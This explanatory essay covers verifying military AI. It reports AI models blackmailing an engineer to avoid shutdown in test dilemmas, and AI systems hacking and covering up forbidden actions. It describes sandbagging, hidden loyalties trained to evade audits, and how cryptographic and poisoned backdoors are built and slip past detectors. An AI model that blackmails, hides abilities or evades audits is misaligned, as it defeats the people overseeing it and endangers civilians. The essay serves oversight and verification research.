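If the army discovers the tampering and wants its old model back, it could train the model again on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the models that had learned to write insecure code, retraining them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained models could pass the standard tests, but still misbehaved when a question contained cues that resembled the insecure code.

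Mixing good examples with bad ones had a similar result. In one experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes for other dishes. The model never gave a misaligned answer when the researchers said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 percent of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. This behavior is much like a backdoor, but it can arise without anyone planning it.

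A drone model with this fault could behave well on every test range and badly only in places that resemble its corrupted training data. Rao and colleagues found another reason to distrust quick repairs: much of the rapid recovery they first saw disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Reinstalling the last signed version from before the tampering is therefore much safer than retraining the corrupted one, even if that loses months of useful updates.

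### How far good values spread

If bad values can spread from a narrow lesson, perhaps good ones can too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly with older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

Training Claude on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much training text. But training directly on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits.

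The researchers had more success with a very different kind of example: conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on the audits. In another experiment, stories about well-behaved AIs, combined with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

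This suggests that armies should not train a weapon on its acceptance test, because the weapon may pass without becoming any safer in other situations. Training examples that explain why an officer held fire may also be more useful than ones that only show him doing so.

The improvements survived the later training that Anthropic uses to make its models more capable. This is encouraging for ordinary updates, but that training was not designed to remove the values. It is therefore weak evidence that they would survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, and the results in *TamperBench* suggest that such an attempt would succeed.

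Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. A military contractor might therefore weaken the model's values by giving it a new name and role, without retraining it.

What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, and then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a supplier's model can't tell from its own examples what values the model will end up with, because the supplier's training affects how the model interprets those examples.

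Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic still had unwanted behaviour to explain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described notable cases involving Claude and other AI systems, including hacking directed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wants its research to help anticipate how training will shape their alignment. These cases don't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training carries over to some new situations. Their dilemmas also involved blackmail and sabotage, which are very different from the decisions a drone would face over a village. If engineers teach a model to spare civilians in farming country, they have no good reason to assume that it will do so in a crowded port, and they would have to test it there before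 anyone armed it.

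## Verifying what values a weapon has

Verification means showing someone who does not simply trust a weapon's owner what the weapon's values are and that they have not changed. An army can test its own weapons at any time, but a hostile neighbour can't test them at all, and even the army's own parliament may have to rely on what officers and suppliers tell it.

Suppose two rival states agree that none of their drones will endanger more than five civilians in one attack. Each must then check four separate claims to verify that the other is complying.

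| Claim | Main method | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The drone contains the approved software | Hashes and attestation | The approved software may be bad |
| The approved software behaves as described | Testing | It may misbehave in a situation nobody tested |
| Nobody has swapped the software since | Inspection | Somebody may swap it after the inspectors leave |
| The army used the drone as agreed | Sealed records | The record may have been false from the start |

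The easiest claim to check is that a drone contains the approved software, because the state that owns the drone can commit itself to a file without showing it to anyone. It does this by giving its rival a hash of the file when the treaty starts. Later, an inspector gets an attestation from the drone's chip of what software is loaded and compares it with that hash.

A hash doesn't reliably hide the contents of a very small file. If a settings file contains only a casualty limit between 0 and 100, the rival can compute all 101 possible hashes and find the match. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. The owner can still prove to the rival that the limit is no higher than five by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact about data without revealing the data.

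The chip is the weak point, because a state that makes its own chips could make one that reports the approved hashes no matter what it is running. The rivals would therefore need a chip that neither could have rigged.

### How many trials are enough

Hashes don't reveal how the software behaves, so somebody has to test it. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks in a share p of the situations it meets. If inspectors run n independent trials, the chance that they see no wrongful attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, they set this chance to 5 percent:

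(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, inspectors would get a clean result less than 5 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

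Showing that a drone fails less than once in 10,000 situations takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, inspectors need about 47,000 trials to reach the same conclusion. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an army that uses 10,000 drones a month could carry out one wrongful attack every month.

The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand video frames from ten flights don't count as 30,000 trials, because a drone that misreads an ambulance in one frame will probably misread it in the next. Running 30,000 live trials, one every ten minutes, would take about seven months without a break. A simulator is much faster, but the inspectors also have to show that it resembles real combat.

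### Triggers that no tester presents

The bound applies only to situations like the ones the inspectors tested. Suppose the drone has a backdoor that makes it treat any bus with a certain symbol on its roof as a troop carrier, and the symbol appears in one ordinary scene in a billion. The chance that 30,000 random trials include the symbol is about 0.003 percent. The drone will almost certainly pass, and the result will be correct, because its failure rate in ordinary scenes is below 1 in 10,000. But someone who knows the symbol can paint it on a bus, and the drone will then attack that bus every time.

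Running more trials hardly helps. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and pieces of words, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years.

Inspectors cannot always find a backdoor by studying the model instead of guessing triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rigged model from an honestly trained one. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with this key can reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

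One of their theorems concerns inspectors who can run the model but not look inside it. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A dishonest trainer can add a signature check to any model, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the rigged model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the honest model. Nobody can forge a valid signature without the key, so testers cannot find even one input on which the two models differ.

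A stronger theorem covers inspectors who have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers that the trainer used. It applies to a simple kind of network that classifies an input x like this:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and uses the data only to set the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer rigs the random numbers so that adding a secret key to x shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the rigged numbers from honestly chosen ones if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

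The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that any weapon has one. The stronger theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a modern recogniser, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether those backdoors could survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to some deeper networks, in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. These backdoors would be hard to use against a drone's camera, because an enemy who paints a bus can't control the exact value of every pixel. Sending a doctored file to a command system would probably be easier.

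The theorems also cover only the detection of backdoors, and a customer may be able to prevent some of them. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure, which would block the backdoor that relies on rigged random numbers. A customer could also add random noise to every input, which disrupts small alterations to the input but fails if the attacker can make larger ones. A defence ministry can insist on such measures when it buys a model, but a state that trains its own weapons is very unlikely to let a rival supervise the training. Tests alone also cannot rule out the hidden judgments that the Pentagon fears in a supplier's model.

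Defenders are in a better position against attackers who can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install the trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. So an attacker can't use this method to install a trigger that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for the defender to reconstruct.

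The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them is the hardest part. It would therefore be most useful after an incident, when an army has recovered some of the scenes that triggered its drones. It doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly, as a weapon's own maker could.

### What audits find

Real attackers may not use the cleverest possible method, so how often auditors succeed in practice also matters. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to find hidden triggers in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one round in which four teams' detectors separated poisoned language models from clean ones perfectly. The researchers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked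 less reliably, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker who doesn't need the trigger to work every time may therefore be harder to catch.

The TrojAI researchers also found triggers that nobody had planted. One image classifier performed very differently on military facilities between 8 and 9 in the morning than at other times. An enemy could exploit a weakness like that just like a planted backdoor, and an inspector who found it might wrongly accuse the weapon's owner of sabotage.

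*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same arithmetic as before, a scanner that raised false alarms on about 20 percent of clean models would still have a 5 percent chance of correctly clearing all 13. The Microsoft scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers.

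*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference responds to each item in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those of several clean models, because all fine-tuning affects some items more than others. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top-scoring item was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar trained backdoors specifically to keep this score low, the method failed, and the backdoors worked just as well.

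Hidden aims can be harder to find than triggers because no single phrase sets them off. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

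- With ordinary conversation, one of the ten guesses was right 35.5 percent of the time.
- With the best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the suspect to continue, this rose to 58.0 percent.
- For the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was only 22.2 percent.

The best tools did not need access to the model's weights or internal calculations, so a state could in principle let a rival use them on its weapon without handing over the software. However, the rival might learn how to fool the weapon.

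Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it. Yet five standard ways of questioning the models never revealed it unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method succeeded more than 17 percent of the time. Checking samples of the training data worked much better. This supports Davidson and colleagues' proposal to let independent experts search the training data of military models for secret loyalties.

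Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a secret loyalty. It orders an audit that would find the loyalty 58 percent of the time and never raises false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 percent

If an audit would detect a problem only 22.2 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the problem exists from 10 percent to 8 percent. A clean audit is therefore useful, but it should provide little reassurance.

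A weapon could also hide its abilities. Suppose a treaty bans drones that target people, and a state trains its drones to act during inspections as if they can't recognise people. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Britain's AI Security Institute organised about a similar problem in language models. One team trained five models, including two that did badly on tests on purpose, and the other team had to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, and only two after it was allowed to retrain them. Both results are worse than random guessing would achieve on average.

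Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. Inspectors might therefore learn more from briefly retraining a copy of a weapon's model than from testing the model unchanged. But some honest models improved too, so inspectors could accuse a state that had hidden nothing.

### Software that changes after the inspection

Even a perfect audit covers only the version of the software that the auditors examined. To check that the drones still run that version, inspectors could visit bases and examine drones chosen at random. If a state has altered 1 percent of its 30,000 drones, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. But if it has altered only ten, perhaps for a small special unit, the chance is about 10 percent, so the inspectors would probably miss them.

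Inspectors can't stop an engineer from loading new software an hour after they leave. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. They recognised that a software switch might be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous, and called it "virtually impossible" to verify that no such option exists. This difficulty already arises with American weapons that are capable of full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous by policy.

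They therefore wanted to check each attack afterwards instead of checking the software beforehand. Their system works like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console, which they call a "glass box" because everyone knows its design, computes a hash of this record and adds the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
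3. The console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly, check the boxes and copy the hashes and times.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks that it matches the hash. The command must have come before the shot.

This scheme suits rivals that won't reveal their code, because the treaty organisation holds only hashes and times, and an enemy who stole them would learn nothing useful about the weapons. It also works fairly well when software changes after an inspection, because the evidence is about the attack itself. Even if a drone destroys its own glass box when it explodes, the victims know when the explosion happened, and the state has to produce a record of a command given just before it.

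But a hash shows only that nobody has altered a record since the army sealed it. The record could still be misleading if, for example, the army seated someone at the console just to press a button whenever the drone's software chose a target. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and the recording would help inspectors notice if an operator approved every attack within a second. Inspectors would have more trouble noticing an operator who waited a plausible ten seconds before approving every attack.

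A state could also build unregistered drones, deny that a drone was its own, or refuse to open its records, though refusing a request from a treaty organisation would at least look suspicious.

The larger difficulty is that cheating has become more attractive. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that the risks of breaking a ban would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Jamming has made those benefits real, because a state that cheated could keep fighting after losing the link to a drone, while a state that obeyed the ban would have to hold fire. Gubrud and Altmann also expected that nobody could hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons require. That is still plausible for a new kind of warship, but much less so for a cheap drone with ordinary recognition software.

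Their method might work better for a treaty that permits autonomous weapons but limits what they may do. At each launch, a glass box could seal the hashes of the drone's software, its casualty limit, its map and the name of the commander. In the two rivals' treaty, this would expose a state that passed an inspection with a limit of 5 and then launched with a limit of 20. It would not reveal whether the state had designed the software to underestimate civilian deaths.

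Such checks also conflict with tamper resistance. An army wants a captured drone to erase its software so that the enemy can't learn how to fool it. But the wreckage is one of the few places where the enemy could check for itself what the drone was running, and if the software is gone, the enemy can't compare it with the hash that the owner declared.

### Verification through chips

More recent proposals focus on the computers that train and run AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys many of them and finds limits on interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) relatively promising. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while running a finished model requires much less communication. Slow connections between groups of chips would make it hard to train such a model but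 still allow people to use one. The survey also covers ways to use general measurements to recognise what chips are doing, and filters that check what people are using a model for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. Using several layers makes sense because inspectors can still check compliance if any one of them fails.

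These methods have an important advantage between rivals, because measuring a chip's activity or limiting its connections doesn't require anyone to hand over code or weights. But they suit huge models much better than drones. A limit designed to stop training runs on thousands of chips wouldn't affect the training of a recogniser with a few million weights. It wouldn't even affect the retraining of O'Brien and colleagues' much larger language models, which took only two chips.

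Chip measures could still help with a large model that runs in a military data centre and advises on targets. A state could agree to let a trusted device report the hash of the model in use every few minutes, which would largely close the gap in monitoring between inspections. But the state could secretly run another model elsewhere, so inspectors would need a good idea of where its powerful chips are. Governments also can't wait until a crisis begins to order the necessary technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some of the research must start early because it has to be done in sequence over a long time.

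### When an update needs a new legal review

Verification also depends on what counts as the approved version. Article 36 requires a review of a "new" weapon, but an army may change a weapon's software every week. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that the review requirement is one of the few rules of the law of armed conflict that apply in peacetime as well as in war. States therefore have time to review a weapon properly before a war, but the hardest decisions about updates come once the fighting has started.

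The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes an example from a symposium. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors on autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. Engineers can write an update within hours, but it is unclear whether lawyers have to review the weapon again before anyone uses it.

*The weapon that changes after you field it*, by British barristers at Pump Court Chambers, argues that an update can make a weapon legally new if it changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. This is a sensible test, because those are the changes that affect whom the weapon kills. The tyre update would probably meet it, because a recogniser that has learned to identify a tank under a pile of tyres might also mistake a civilian lorry carrying tyres for a tank.

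A review doesn't have to take weeks, however. An army could keep a secret collection of 30,000 scenes and run the old and new versions of the recogniser on it. At 100 scenes a second, each version would take five minutes. If the two versions gave different results for 40 scenes, a lawyer could look at them all within an hour and would notice if the new version classified lorries as targets. The engineers who train the recogniser must not see the collection, or they could train it to pass. The comparison would not find a hidden trigger, but it would catch many honest mistakes, which are probably more common.

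Under American policy, the senior officials would arguably have to approve the weapon again, because tyres on tanks are a new countermeasure and the update is a new algorithm. But the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases, and nearly every update may be urgent in a war against an inventive enemy.

States disagree about how much software the reviews should cover. The Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* argues that it may be "cavalier" not to review software that finds and ranks targets, even if a person makes the final decision to attack. Others reply that a state whose reviews cover only weapons does not have to examine software that supports decisions. On their view, an army would not need a legal review to retrain the software that directs where its drones search.

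Little is known about how most states review weapons. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* says that many countries accept the need for reviews but that the practical steps are less well known. It adds that the ICRC is updating its guide to reviews. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes a seminar where states compared their reviews under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

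The ICRC has recommended that states review a weapon again if new evidence emerges after they deploy it. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) found no evidence that states did this, and no good evidence that national reviews had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. Some states may have improved since then. But the Geneva text of 2026 has no rule on repeat reviews, so each state still decides for itself when an update has changed a weapon enough to count as a new one.
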